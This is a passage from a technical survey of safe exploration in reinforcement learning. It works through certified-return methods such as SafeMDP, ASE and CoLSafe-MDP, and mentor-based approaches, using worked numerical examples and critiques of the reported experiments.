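Let C be the current certified set. At the start C is home, a set of safe states between which the agent can travel without leaving the set. A single state is enough if the agent can stay there. The agent first collects the states that it can judge safe from C:

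F = all s such that l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in C.

A state in F may still lie beyond unsafe ground, or have no safe way out. Two operators check for this:

reach(C) = C and every state that the agent can enter from C in one move,

ret(F, C) = C and every state in F from which one move leads into C.

The way back may take several moves. The agent therefore applies ret again to the enlarged set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result, ret*(F, C), contains every state from which the agent can get back to C by a path inside F. The new certified set is

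C_new = F ∩ reach(C) ∩ ret*(F, C).

A reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why the agent needs a way back if every state it enters is safe. The reason can be seen in an example with a short line of cells.

### Two expansions on a line of cells

In this example, five cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is home, h = 0 and L = 2 per cell. The agent can move one cell in either direction, except that it can drop off a ledge from cell 1 to cell 2 but cannot climb back. A ramp leads from cell 3 up to cell 1.

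| Measurement | Interval after intersection | Cells judged safe (F) | Certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| At cell 0 | 3 to 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| At cell 1 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| At cell 1 again | 4.2 to 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |

After the measurement at cell 0, the value of cell 1 is at least 3 − 2 = 1, so cell 1 is safe. The agent can go there and come back, and the certified set grows for the first time.

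After the measurement at cell 1, cell 2 is safe too, because its lower bound is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. But the only move out of cell 2 leads to cell 3, where the lower bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. An agent that dropped to cell 2 now would be unharmed but stuck, with no move it could call safe, so the return operator excludes cell 2.

The agent chooses where to measure next by looking for what Turchetta and colleagues call expanders, certified states where a measurement as high as u(s) would bring a new state into F. Cell 1 is an expander, since 5 − 4 = 1 would make cell 3 safe, but cell 0 isn't, since 4 − 6 = −2. The agent measures at cell 1 again and gets an interval from 4.2 to 5.3, but keeps the earlier upper end of 5 because it is lower. Now 4.2 − 4 = 0.2, so cell 3 is safe. The return operator adds cell 3, because of the ramp, and then cell 2, because it leads to cell 3. Cell 2 joins the certified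 set first because it is one move away, and cell 3, which is two moves away, joins on the next pass.

When there are several expanders, the agent goes to the one with the widest interval, by the shortest safe path.

### How much the agent eventually explores

Suppose the agent knew g to within ε on every certified state. It could run the same procedure with g(s′) − ε in place of l(s′) until the set stopped growing. Call the final set Z(ε). Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if βₜ is large enough, the agent never enters an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − α. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements, the certified set contains all of Z(ε) and nothing outside Z(0). Their bound on the number of measurements increases with the size of Z(0) and with 1/ε².

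Even Z(0) can leave out states that are safe and have a safe way back. Suppose the true values of cells 0 to 4 are 3.5, 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The best lower bound for cell 4, from cell 3, is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so no amount of measuring will certify cell 4. A finer grid reduces this loss because the agent extrapolates over a shorter distance at each step.

The guarantee needs very wide intervals. The theorem sets

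βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/α),

where B limits how irregular g can be and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can give about g. With α = 0.05, and even if γₜ were only 1, the interval would extend at least 90 standard deviations to each side after one measurement and 488 after 525 measurements. No agent could explore much with intervals like these.

### A crater on Mars

In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, so the confidence interval extends 1.4 standard deviations to each side. They simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre piece of Mars, using one-metre cells where Moldovan and Abbeel had used 20-metre ones. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. Because it may be able to go down a slope that it cannot climb, each move has a safety value, instead of each state. The value is the drop in height along the move, and the threshold corresponds to a climb of 25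 degrees, which leaves a margin of 11 centimetres per metre.

The rover starts on fairly flat ground. One corner of the map has a hill too steep to climb, and another has a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. Each version of the algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
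| No expanders: measure the most uncertain safe move | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Drove across the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The version without a return condition gets stuck even though every move meets the safety threshold, just like an agent that drops to cell 2. The version without a safety threshold checks for a way back, but the check rules nothing out because the transition model treats Mars as flat and every place as reachable from every other.

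The experiment shows that the rover needs both checks, but it does not test the theorem. At 1.4 standard deviations, the true value of a given move lies below its interval about 8% of the time, even if the Gaussian process describes the terrain correctly. Turchetta and colleagues say they chose β to aim for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They also judged each move by its own interval and used L only to find expanders. They had to tune the Gaussian process so that the rover would explore while staying safe, and a rover on unknown terrain has no data for that tuning.

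Reviewers of the SafeMDP paper by Turchetta and colleagues raised related doubts. One wrote that L is rarely known in practice and that a cautiously high value makes exploration slow. The same reviewer added that an obstacle can make L infinite, since the safety value may drop abruptly where a robot hits a wall. Two reviewers noted the lack of a comparison with the 2012 method, which SafeMDP was meant to improve on.

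### When the moves themselves are unknown

SafeMDP needs a transition model and a safety value that the agent can measure. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) requires neither. Its agent knows how to move around inside home but knows nothing about moves elsewhere. A state counts as safe if the agent can be certain of getting home from it, so safety and reversibility are the same thing.

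The smoothness assumption now applies to the moves. If the agent takes the same action in two states, the distance between the outcomes is at most L_s times the distance between the states. If it takes two different actions in the same state, the distance between the outcomes is at most L_a times the distance between the actions. Suppose the agent has seen action a′ in state s′ lead to s″. The outcome of an untried action a in state s must then lie within

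L_s·d(s, s′) + L_a·d(a, a′)

of s″. Each observed move gives such a ball, and the outcome set O(s, a) is the intersection of all the balls.

The agent adds a state s to the certified set C if some action a has an outcome set O(s, a) that lies entirely in C. It repeats this until C stops growing. While exploring, it takes an action only if all its outcomes are in C.

If both constants are correct, the agent can always get home in a finite number of moves, because every state added to C has an action certain to lead either home or to a state added earlier. This guarantee holds with certainty and involves no α, because a single observation shows what a deterministic move does. The agent sees where it has landed before it chooses its next action, so one policy works in every model that fits the data.

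The procedure is a worst-case recursion over a rectangular set. It can be too cautious because the outcomes it guards against may not all be consistent with a single smooth model.

### A robot in the mud

In one of the test worlds of Bıyık and colleagues, a robot jumps along a line. Its home is the firm ground between −3 and 3, and the mud on either side shortens its jumps. The share of a jump lost to the mud rises steadily from zero at a distance of 3 from the centre to one at a distance of 9, where the robot can no longer move. The longest jump is 12. For this world, L_a = 1 and L_s = 3 are valid constants.

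To keep the numbers simple, suppose the robot has observed two moves. A jump of −3 from position 3 landed at 0, and a jump of +3 from position −3 also landed at 0. Can it get back from position 4, where it has never been? Position 4 is a distance of 1 from position 3, so a jump of −3 from there must land within 3 × 1 = 3 of 0. All those landing points are in home, so position 4 is certified. (The jump would in fact land at 1.5.)

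From 4.2, the same jump lands within 3.6 of 0. That range is wider than home but fits inside the set from −4 to 4 that the robot has just certified, so the robot certifies 4.2 as well. Further passes move the edge to 4.33, then 4.44, and towards a limit of 4.5, without any new data.

The robot may now try a jump of +1 from position 3. This differs by 4 from the jump it has already seen there, so the robot must land within 4 of 0, where every position is certified. It lands at 4, then jumps by −3 and lands at 1.5. With this observation, the right-hand edge moves from 4.5 to 5.25.

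### What goes wrong if the constant is too low

A constant that is too high keeps the guarantee but makes exploration less efficient, as Bıyık and colleagues note. In the mud, only the longest jumps require L_s to be 3, and a constant of 1.5 would be enough for jumps of length 3. With only the two original observations, the edge of the certified set is at 3L_s/(L_s − 1) for any L_s above 1.

| Assumed L_s | Certified positions | Comparison with the truth |
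|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 4.5 from the centre | half of the returnable range |
| 2 | up to 6 | two thirds of it |
| 1.5 | up to 9 | all of it |
| 1.4 | up to 10.5 | includes places where the robot cannot move |
| 1 | the whole line | the same error without limit |

A constant of 1.4 is only 7% below the lowest value that is correct for these jumps, but it can leave the robot unable to return. From position 3, a jump of +7 must land within 10 of 0, and all those positions appear to be certified, so the rule allows the jump. The robot lands at 10 and stays there permanently. As with a confidence set that excludes the true model, the error makes the certified set larger, so exploration seems to be going well.

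A cautious jump could have revealed the mistake. With L_s = 1.4, a jump of −3 from position 4 should land within 1.4 of 0, but it lands at 1.5. This leaves the outcome set for that jump empty, which proves that a constant is wrong. But the rule does not make the robot try this jump before the long one. A program must also check explicitly for empty outcome sets, because they pass the test trivially, as an empty model set would.

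Bıyık and colleagues assume someone has estimated the constants beforehand. They suggest the agent could instead learn them as it goes, but the deterministic guarantee would then no longer hold.

### The 2019 simulations

To choose among the moves it may safely try, their agent computes how much the result of each is expected to shrink the outcome sets of all states and actions, then divides this by the number of moves needed to get there and try it. Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule with random moves, random choice among safe moves, and a rule that maximises the expected growth of the certified set.

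In the mud, the robot that moved at random got stuck after a few jumps. The rule based on shrinking outcome sets enlarged the certified set most efficiently. Maximising immediate growth worked well early but later did worse than even choosing randomly among safe moves.

The other world has hills that become too steep for the robot far from the centre. Positions up to 6.6 on either side are returnable, and jumps are at most 0.3 long. The robot that moved at random never got stuck, because its jumps were short and the ground near home slopes inward. It also explored better than the robot that chose randomly among safe moves, so the safety rule alone made exploration worse with no visible benefit. The robot that maximised immediate growth certified positions as far as 6.2 on one side but only 1.7 on the other. It stayed near the far edge from about the 220th action to the end of a run of 2,000.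 The rule based on shrinking outcome sets again did best, but no method certified the whole returnable range within 600 actions.

Both worlds have only one dimension, and the method would be much slower with more dimensions. The agent has to explore the edge of the certified set piece by piece, and the number of states on that edge grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even with one dimension, the muddy world needed 101 sampled positions and 121 sampled jumps.

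### A cheaper estimator in 2026

SafeMDP's main computational burden is updating its Gaussian process, since the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process but keeps the reach and return operators and the intersected intervals. As in SafeMDP, the agent knows where every move leads.

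Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety value of a cell by a weighted average of all measurements within a distance λ, a method known as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. With equal weights and n measurements in range, the interval extends to each side by

Lλ + (σ/n) √(1 + n) √(2 ln((2S/α) √(1 + n))),

where σ describes the size of the noise and S is the number of cells. The term Lλ covers the error from averaging over places where the safety value may differ, and it does not shrink as data accumulate. In an experiment with 400 cells, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and α = 0.05. The half-width is then 0.33 after one measurement in range, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08.

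The agent stores a few running sums for each cell. A new measurement changes only the sums of cells within λ, so the update time doesn't grow with the number of past measurements. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the agent never enters an unsafe cell. Their guarantee requires a known L but not the bound B. After a finite number of moves, the agent's intervals are narrow enough for it to stop exploring and collect rewards inside the certified set.

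CoLSafe-MDP was compared with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method based on Gaussian processes, on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain where one sixth of the cells are too steep.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Time to explore, in seconds | 0.79 | 10.73 |
| Time to collect rewards, in seconds | 35.04 | 75.85 |
| Unsafe cells entered | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states reported | 1,979 | 674 |

The clear gain in speed matters for a rover with a small computer. In the 400-cell world, CoLSafe-MDP's running time also barely changed between 50 and 300 iterations, although the algorithm needed more iterations than SNO-MDP to enlarge its certified set.

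The other results are weaker evidence. The reported 1,979 certified cells cannot fit in a grid of 1,600, of which only about 1,330 are safe. If the figure of 674 for SNO-MDP is correct, CoLSafe-MDP certified at most about twice as many cells, whereas Murali and colleagues conclude that it certified nearly three times as many. The version of SNO-MDP in the comparison also stops enlarging its certified set early, once the best policy no longer heads for new cells, so its smaller set is partly by design. The Mars runs used the same L as the artificial world, but Murali and colleagues do not show that the Martian slopes satisfy it. Without that, the theorem does not guarantee the absence of unsafe moves, which was observed on one map.

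## 2020 to 2021: certified return when transitions are random and unknown

One try shows where an action leads only if the action has a single outcome. When outcomes are random, even a thousand good results do not rule out a bad one on the next try, so an agent cannot certify an action until it knows every state the action may lead to. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, posted in 2020 and published in 2021) addresses this problem with an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). ASE certifies almost-sure return in a finite world whose transition probabilities the agent does not know at the start.

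### What a known smallest probability buys

ASE takes as input p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability, or a lower bound on it. Suppose p_min is 0.05. Each try of an action reaches any given state it can lead to with probability at least 0.05, so 90 tries all miss that state with probability at most 0.95⁹⁰, just under 0.01. If the action can lead to five states, 122 tries reveal all of them with probability at least 0.99. The agent can then treat any state it has not seen result from that action as an impossible outcome of it.

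This solves the problem that stopped the rover after 1,000 climbs without a fall. If p_min is known to be 0.05, the chance that the rover has overlooked the pit is below 10⁻²².

ASE itself uses a stricter test. It builds an L1 confidence set for each action and waits until the set's radius is below p_min/2. The table compares the two tests for an action with five possible next states and α = 0.01.

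| p_min | Tries to see a given next state with probability 0.99 | Tries to shrink the L1 radius to p_min/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 25,600 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 640,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 64 million |

The L1 test needs so many more tries because it estimates how likely each outcome is, whereas almost-sure return depends only on which outcomes are possible. The extra tries do protect an agent whose p_min is too high. If a pit has probability 0.001, the agent has about a 90% chance of not seeing it in 90 tries, but will almost certainly see it in 25,600. Seeing it once is enough, because ASE counts every outcome it has observed as possible, however rare.

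Once the radius is small enough, all models in the confidence set have the same support for that action. The models are then equivalent for return policies that use only such actions, so uniform return and per-model return are the same condition, which a graph search can check.

### Learning about an action without trying it

The agent may not try an action it has not certified, so it cannot count that action's outcomes. Roderick and colleagues compare the agent to a tightrope walker who practises on a low rope before crossing between two towers. Their agent receives two functions that describe such analogies between actions. One matches next states, so that position 5 on the practice rope corresponds to position 5 on the real one. The other, Δ, bounds the L1 distance between the two actions' transition probabilities after this matching.

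If the agent has practised an action until its L1 radius is r, it can use the same estimate for an analogous untried action with radius r + Δ. It treats the untried action's outcomes as known when r + Δ is below p_min/2. The looser the analogy, the larger Δ is and the more practice the agent needs. With p_min = 0.05 and Δ = 0.0125, r must shrink to 0.0125, which takes about 102,500 tries instead of 25,600.

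### What each assumption is for

The agent starts in a home, a set of safe states and actions within which it can get from any state to any other. Without a home, it could not guarantee that even its first step was safe, and if parts of the home were disconnected, it might get stuck before it had practised what it needed. It also knows which actions are dangerous in themselves, but not which harmless-looking actions make danger unavoidable later, as when a tightrope walker loses balance a moment before falling.

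Without p_min, no number of tries would rule out a rare fall, so the certified set could never grow beyond home. It also could not grow without analogies, because every action outside home would stay untried.

The assumption about travel time affects efficiency, not safety. It requires that, within any connected region, the agent can reach any state with probability at least one half in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the world. Otherwise the agent could take exponentially long to reach the place where it has to practise. As an example of a violation, Roderick and colleagues give a walker who moves forward or back with equal probability, but on a finite line this walker satisfies the assumption, covering 20 cells in about 400 steps. A walker who moves back three times out of four would violate it, because covering the same distance would take billions of steps.

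The strongest assumption concerns return paths. For any certified set and any action at its edge from which a safe return is possible, there must be a return path on which every uncertified step has an analogue inside the set, with Δ at most p_min/4. A walker who has practised crossing but never turning round does not meet this condition. If the assumption fails, the agent stays safe, but it may never certify the crossing and may follow a poor policy forever. Roderick and colleagues concede that the assumption looks stringent, but argue that an agent needs it to match the best safe policy.

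### Why safety without return is not enough

An agent could instead try to certify any region where it can stay unharmed, whether or not it can leave. Roderick and colleagues call such a region a safe island when the agent knows of no safe way back from it. The island is "true" if no safe way back exists, and "false" if one exists but the agent has not yet certified it. The bottom of the ledge in the earlier row of cells was a false safe island until the agent had measured enough to trust the ramp.

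Getting stuck on a true island does not count against the agent's later decisions, because even the best safe policy would have to stay there. On a false island, the best policy might leave and earn far more elsewhere. The agent cannot follow that policy, and a small island may offer nowhere to practise the way out. To enter only true islands, the agent would have to examine every possible way back from each one and show that none is safe, which Roderick and colleagues consider too demanding in many practical settings.

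ASE therefore requires a path home that succeeds with probability one and involves no dangerous actions. Its benchmark is the best policy that never leaves the region where such a path exists. This excludes high-reward states with no such path back, even if the agent could stay in them safely forever.

### Adding a whole return path at once

The deterministic method of Bıyık and colleagues added a state to the certified set when some action was sure to lead from that state into the set. When transitions are random, this rule can miss routes home that contain loops. Suppose a rover can drop over a ledge at the edge of home, and has learned from practice the possible outcomes of every action it can take below the ledge.

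| Action | Possible outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from home | Gully or Ramp | certified |
| Walk along Gully | Ramp or still Gully | certified |
| Climb Ramp | home or back down to Gully | certified |
| Take the chimney in Gully | home or Pit | rejected |
| Wait in Pit | Pit | rejected |

The rover can get home from Gully with probability one by walking to Ramp and trying the climb until it succeeds. But neither state can be added to the certified set before the other, because the walk from Gully leads to Ramp, and the rover may slide back to Gully when it tries to climb.

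ASE instead starts by provisionally accepting all five actions, then makes three passes to remove the ones that fail. The first pass removes actions that the rover could not reach from the certified set, of which there are none here. The second removes actions from which no path leads back, which eliminates waiting in Pit. The third removes actions that might lead to a state with no accepted action left, which eliminates the chimney. ASE repeats the passes until nothing changes, then certifies the drop, the walk and the climb together.

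If the rover had not tried the climb enough times, Ramp would have no accepted action. The third pass would then also remove the walk and the drop, even though there is no uncertainty about where either leads.

To decide what to practise, the agent plans the most rewarding policy under the most favourable model in its confidence set. If it has certified everything this plan might visit, it follows the plan. Otherwise it looks at the actions where the plan leaves the certified set and searches outwards from them, one move at a time, for actions whose outcomes it does not know. It then practises their analogues inside the certified set. If nothing is left to practise, it permanently rules out those edge actions and makes a new plan. The assumption about return paths ensures that it never rules out an action from which it could have returned.

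### The guarantee and its price

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and is at most ε worse than the best returnable policy on all but a limited number of steps. The guarantee can cover an endless run because the agent counts only the first m tries of each action in each state. It therefore computes a finite number of confidence sets and can divide α among them.

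With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, the number of poor steps is at most of the order

H · m · S · A · ln(1/α) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where H is a planning horizon that grows with the travel time. (The proof has H² where the theorem has H. Both are polynomial.) The number of tries m is of the order

(S + ln(SA/e)) / e², with e = min(p_min, ε(1 − γ)², 1/H²).

For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, e is at most 0.0001, so m is at least about ten billion, ignoring constants. With p_min at 0.05, m is this large almost entirely because of the need to find a near-optimal policy, rather than the need to certify return. Roderick and colleagues do not present the bound as tight, and they rely on experiments to show how efficient ASE is.

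### Two small game worlds

The first test world is a grid with a central 7-by-7 island and four 5-by-5 islands around it, separated by strips of dangerous cells one cell wide. The agent can jump over a strip, but 60% of the time it lands to the left or right of its target. The other world is a platform game in which jumps are high from concrete, low from sand, and either with equal probability from ice. Some jumps lead to a fall that the agent cannot stop.

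The table shows how many unsafe states each method entered on average. MBIE, like UCRL2, plans for the most favourable plausible model, and epsilon-greedy sometimes acts at random. All the methods could use the analogies.

| Method | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| R-max and epsilon-greedy, confined to the certified set | 0 | 0 |

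ASE also took far fewer poor steps than the other safe methods. In the platform game, it explored mostly the right side of the first island, where the surface matches the islands ahead, while the safe version of R-max explored much more widely.

These results show that the certification works when its assumptions hold, but the experiments didn't test those assumptions, because neither world contained a rare trap or a misleading analogy. The analogies were exact, with Δ = 0 for the same action on the same surface or within five cells. The rarest outcome of a move in the grid had probability 0.3, so 13 tries would include it at least once with probability 0.99.

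### Do the analogies assume the answer?

One objection to ASE is that the analogies already contain what the agent is supposed to learn. Someone who can truthfully tell the agent that the high rope behaves like the practice rope must already know how the high rope behaves.

Suppose wind makes the agent fall with probability 0.05 at each step on the high rope but never on the low practice rope, and Δ is wrongly stated as zero. After enough practice, the agent certifies the crossing. If the trip takes 20 steps out and 20 back, the agent survives with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. More practice cannot reveal the mistake, because all the data come from the practice rope.

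The agent is told less than the objection implies. If one action can lead somewhere that its analogue cannot, their L1 distance is at least p_min. For certification, an analogy with Δ below p_min/2 therefore only tells the agent that the same outcomes are possible in both places. The agent must still learn those outcomes from experience. One such analogy can also cover many states. For example, the whole world of the platform game consists of three kinds of surface and the air.

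Some prior knowledge is unavoidable. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that no algorithm can guarantee to avoid traps in an arbitrary environment. Moldovan and Abbeel's method gets its knowledge of untried places from its beliefs, and the later deterministic methods get theirs from smoothness constants. ASE's guarantee depends on the quality of its analogies, but a method without them would need another source of knowledge.

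### Asking someone who knows

An agent that cannot test an action safely may be able to ask an adviser. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound on the agent's regret, its total shortfall in reward, when it can hand decisions to an adviser. The bound applies to a finite list of models with finitely many states. According to Plaut and colleagues, the adviser must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one, and the agent can eventually do better than the adviser. The agent doesn't need a measure of similarity between states, because in a finite world it can eventually ask about every state.

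Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in an infinite world, an agent that asks for help ever more rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their construction places situations on a line divided into many short sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With a million situations, about 32,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess almost everywhere. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, yet the agent has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

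This result does not apply if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In the 2025 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, whose guarantee was described earlier, a learning rule proposes an action at each step. The agent then looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help as a safeguard and the mentor chose that same action. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor would do. It also asks at random moments to improve the learning rule.

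The agent needs to measure distances between states, but it does not need p_min, a home or a model of the transitions. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent borrows the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next states change by at most L times the distance between the two states. A wrong proposal that passes the check therefore adds at most Lε to the risk. Over T steps in an n-dimensional state space, the number of wrong proposals grows roughly as T^(1/(2n + 2)), while the algorithm sets ε to T^(−2/(2n + 2)). The total added risk is at most L times the product of these two quantities, which shrinks as T grows.

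This also gives a form of return guarantee. The agent's probability of being home at a given time is almost the same as the mentor's would be from the same starting state. But the agent inherits the mentor's mistakes, and it never gets a certified way back that it could check before setting out.

More dimensions require many more questions and steps. Over a million steps, there are about 32,000 random questions alone in one dimension, 100,000 in two and 530,000 in ten. In ten dimensions, the bound on the added risk shrinks as T^(−1/22), where T is the number of steps, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 10²² times as many steps, even ignoring a logarithmic factor.

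Asking for help therefore only partly answers the objection about analogies. The mentor can tell the agent what is safe, but the agent still has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. If a new state looks close to a familiar one but differs in a way that matters, the agent will not ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, and that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains an open problem.

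Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do not use a distance. Their agent considers very low rewards possible, although the true rewards are never negative. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Whenever the total reward it expects falls below a threshold, it hands control to a mentor. They prove that the agent's own policy never triggers an event that a sufficiently short program can recognise unless a mentor has triggered it first. If falling into a trap is such an event and the mentors avoid it, so does the agent.

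This agent is a theoretical ideal, based on a form of Bayesian reasoning that no computer can carry out exactly. It lets a mentor take over at random times so it can learn from what the mentor does. These periods become rarer only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule in the theorem, a mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps.

An agent can also get help after a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm may push an object out of reach, and the agent can then call a person to reset the scene. Resetting works only if a person can undo the damage, so a trap here is a state the robot cannot escape without its supervisor's help. The agent can also ask whether a given state is reversible.

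*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) presents an algorithm that relies on caution instead of a mentor. Its regret grows more slowly than time if situations come from a fixed distribution, even though a single action can do irreparable harm. The result is for bandit problems, in which an action does not affect which situation comes next, so the agent never has to return to an earlier situation.

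## 2020 to 2026: continuous systems whose dynamics are learned on the way

A drone or a racing car almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so it cannot count where each action led, as an agent in a finite world can. It has to apply what it learned at one position and speed to others nearby. Since 2020 several groups have handled this by learning a function that predicts the next state and putting an error band around it. The agent may carry out a plan only if it works for every function inside the band.

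### An early form without guarantees

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) used no model of the dynamics in *Leave no Trace*. They trained two policies together, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that then tries to return the robot to its starting position. Training the reset policy also yields an estimate, Q, of how well that policy will do after a given action. If the reset policy's only reward is 1 for a successful reset, Q estimates the probability of return. Before each forward action, the program checks Q, and if it is below a threshold, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over.

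A neural network's estimate of Q may be far off in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues used an ensemble, usually of 20 networks that start from different random weights. A cautious version of the program aborts if any network's estimate is below the threshold, while a bold version aborts only if all the estimates are below it. In a small grid world, only the bold version explored efficiently. On simulated robots, the choice made little difference.

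In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck that it can knock out of reach, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A robot running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets. But nothing ensures that any network in the ensemble is right. A robot that nobody can reset would also learn about danger too late because, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset.

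### A band around a learned function

The later methods assume that the next state is f(x, u) plus noise, where x is the current state, u the control input and f an unknown function. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (September 2025) models f with Gaussian processes, which SafeMDP had used for the safety of states. After n updates, the process for each component of f gives an estimate μₙ(x, u) and a standard deviation σₙ(x, u). The model set Fₙ contains every function f with

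|f(x, u) − μₖ(x, u)| ≤ bₖ σₖ(x, u) for all x and u, and for every update k up to n.

Since the earlier bands stay in force, the set can only shrink. The multiplier is

bₙ = B + √(2Gₙ + 2 ln(d/α)),

where d is the number of state components, α the permitted failure probability, and Gₙ the information that the data carry about f. B is an upper bound on the norm of f, a number that measures how sharply f varies relative to the kernel, the designer's rule for how closely the values at neighbouring points resemble each other. If B is correct, the true function lies inside every band with probability at least 1 − α.

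### Plans that work for every function in the band

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) required every exploratory trip to end in the initial safe set for all models in a confidence set. The 2025 work builds a theory of exploration on the same requirement. A plan is a list of H control rules, one for each step, and home is a set of states where the agent can stay safely.

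Pessimistic plans: those that satisfy the constraints and end in home for every f in Fₙ.

Truly safe plans: those that do so for the true function.

Optimistic plans: those that do so for at least one f in Fₙ.

In each case the plan must work for all possible noise. Under the last two definitions, it must also stay a small margin ε away from the constraints. A pessimistic plan is a uniform return policy with a deadline. If the true function is in the set, every pessimistic plan is truly safe. In that case every truly safe plan is also optimistic, if we ignore the margins.

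Suppose an electric boat has 30 seconds of power left for its trip back to harbour. It moves through the water at 2 metres per second, against a steady outward current whose true speed is 0.8 metres per second. The table shows how far from the harbour the boat can turn round and still get back.

| Current according to the band (m/s) | Furthest pessimistic trip | Furthest truly safe trip | Furthest optimistic trip |
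|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 15 m | 36 m | 45 m |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 30 m | 36 m | 39 m |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 34.5 m | 36 m | 37.5 m |

The boat makes only trips that the pessimistic limit allows. Each measurement of the current narrows the band, bringing the limits on either side closer to the truth.

### Why every trip yields data

An agent that does not know its dynamics cannot steer exactly to the place it wants to measure. The 2025 exploration algorithm therefore looks for a pessimistic plan that, according to at least one function in the set, passes through a state where the band is wider than a threshold ε_d. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the agent reaches the uncertain region. If the real path departs from it, the agent must have passed through some other point where its model was poor. In both cases, the agent takes at least one measurement where the band is wider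 than a smaller threshold ε_c.

The gap between the two thresholds depends on how quickly errors grow along the way:

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η)(1 + q + q² + … + q^(H−1)), with q = L + L_w.

L limits how fast neighbouring trajectories spread apart in one step, L_w limits how fast the band's width changes from place to place, and η is the largest possible noise. For 31-step plans, the length used in the experiments, the sum in brackets is about 182 if q is 1.1 and about 575,000 if q is 1.5. The guarantee is therefore weak for systems whose trajectories spread quickly.

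The exploration theorem assumes a correct B, smooth dynamics and control rules, and a home with three properties. Home never shrinks as the agent learns, the agent can stay in it forever, and it can steer between any two states of home within a fixed time. The last two must hold for every function in the set. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the agent satisfies the constraints at all times, and exploration ends after at most n trips, where n is the largest integer with

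n/(bₙ²Γₙ) ≤ C/ε_c².

Γₙ is the most information that n trips can provide, and C depends on the length of the plans and the noise. The limit is finite because bₙ²Γₙ grows more slowly than n for the usual kernels. Halving ε_c raises the limit at least fourfold. When exploration ends, the pessimistic plans include every truly safe plan that the agent can reach by gradually changing a pessimistic plan without passing through an unsafe one. The agent may first have to move to the right starting point inside home. The noise sets a minimum for the margin ε.

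An agent with a particular task doesn't need to learn the dynamics everywhere. A second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the highest reward possible under an optimistic plan with the highest reward a pessimistic plan guarantees, and stops exploring when the two are close. After a useful measurement, the agent makes a new plan from where it is instead of first returning home. The rest of the old plan still leads home for every function in the set, because the set has only shrunk. The theorem for SageDynX also requires the agent to know the dynamics inside home to within ε_c, and it guarantees near-optimal reward only over H steps.

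For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice, any algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε²)(ln 1/ε)^(d/2) samples in the worst case. The bound for SageDynX has 2d in place of d/2, so it is larger by a factor of (ln 1/ε)^(3d/2), ignoring constants. For a six-dimensional drone and ε = 0.01, that factor is about a million.

### A simulated drone and a simulated car

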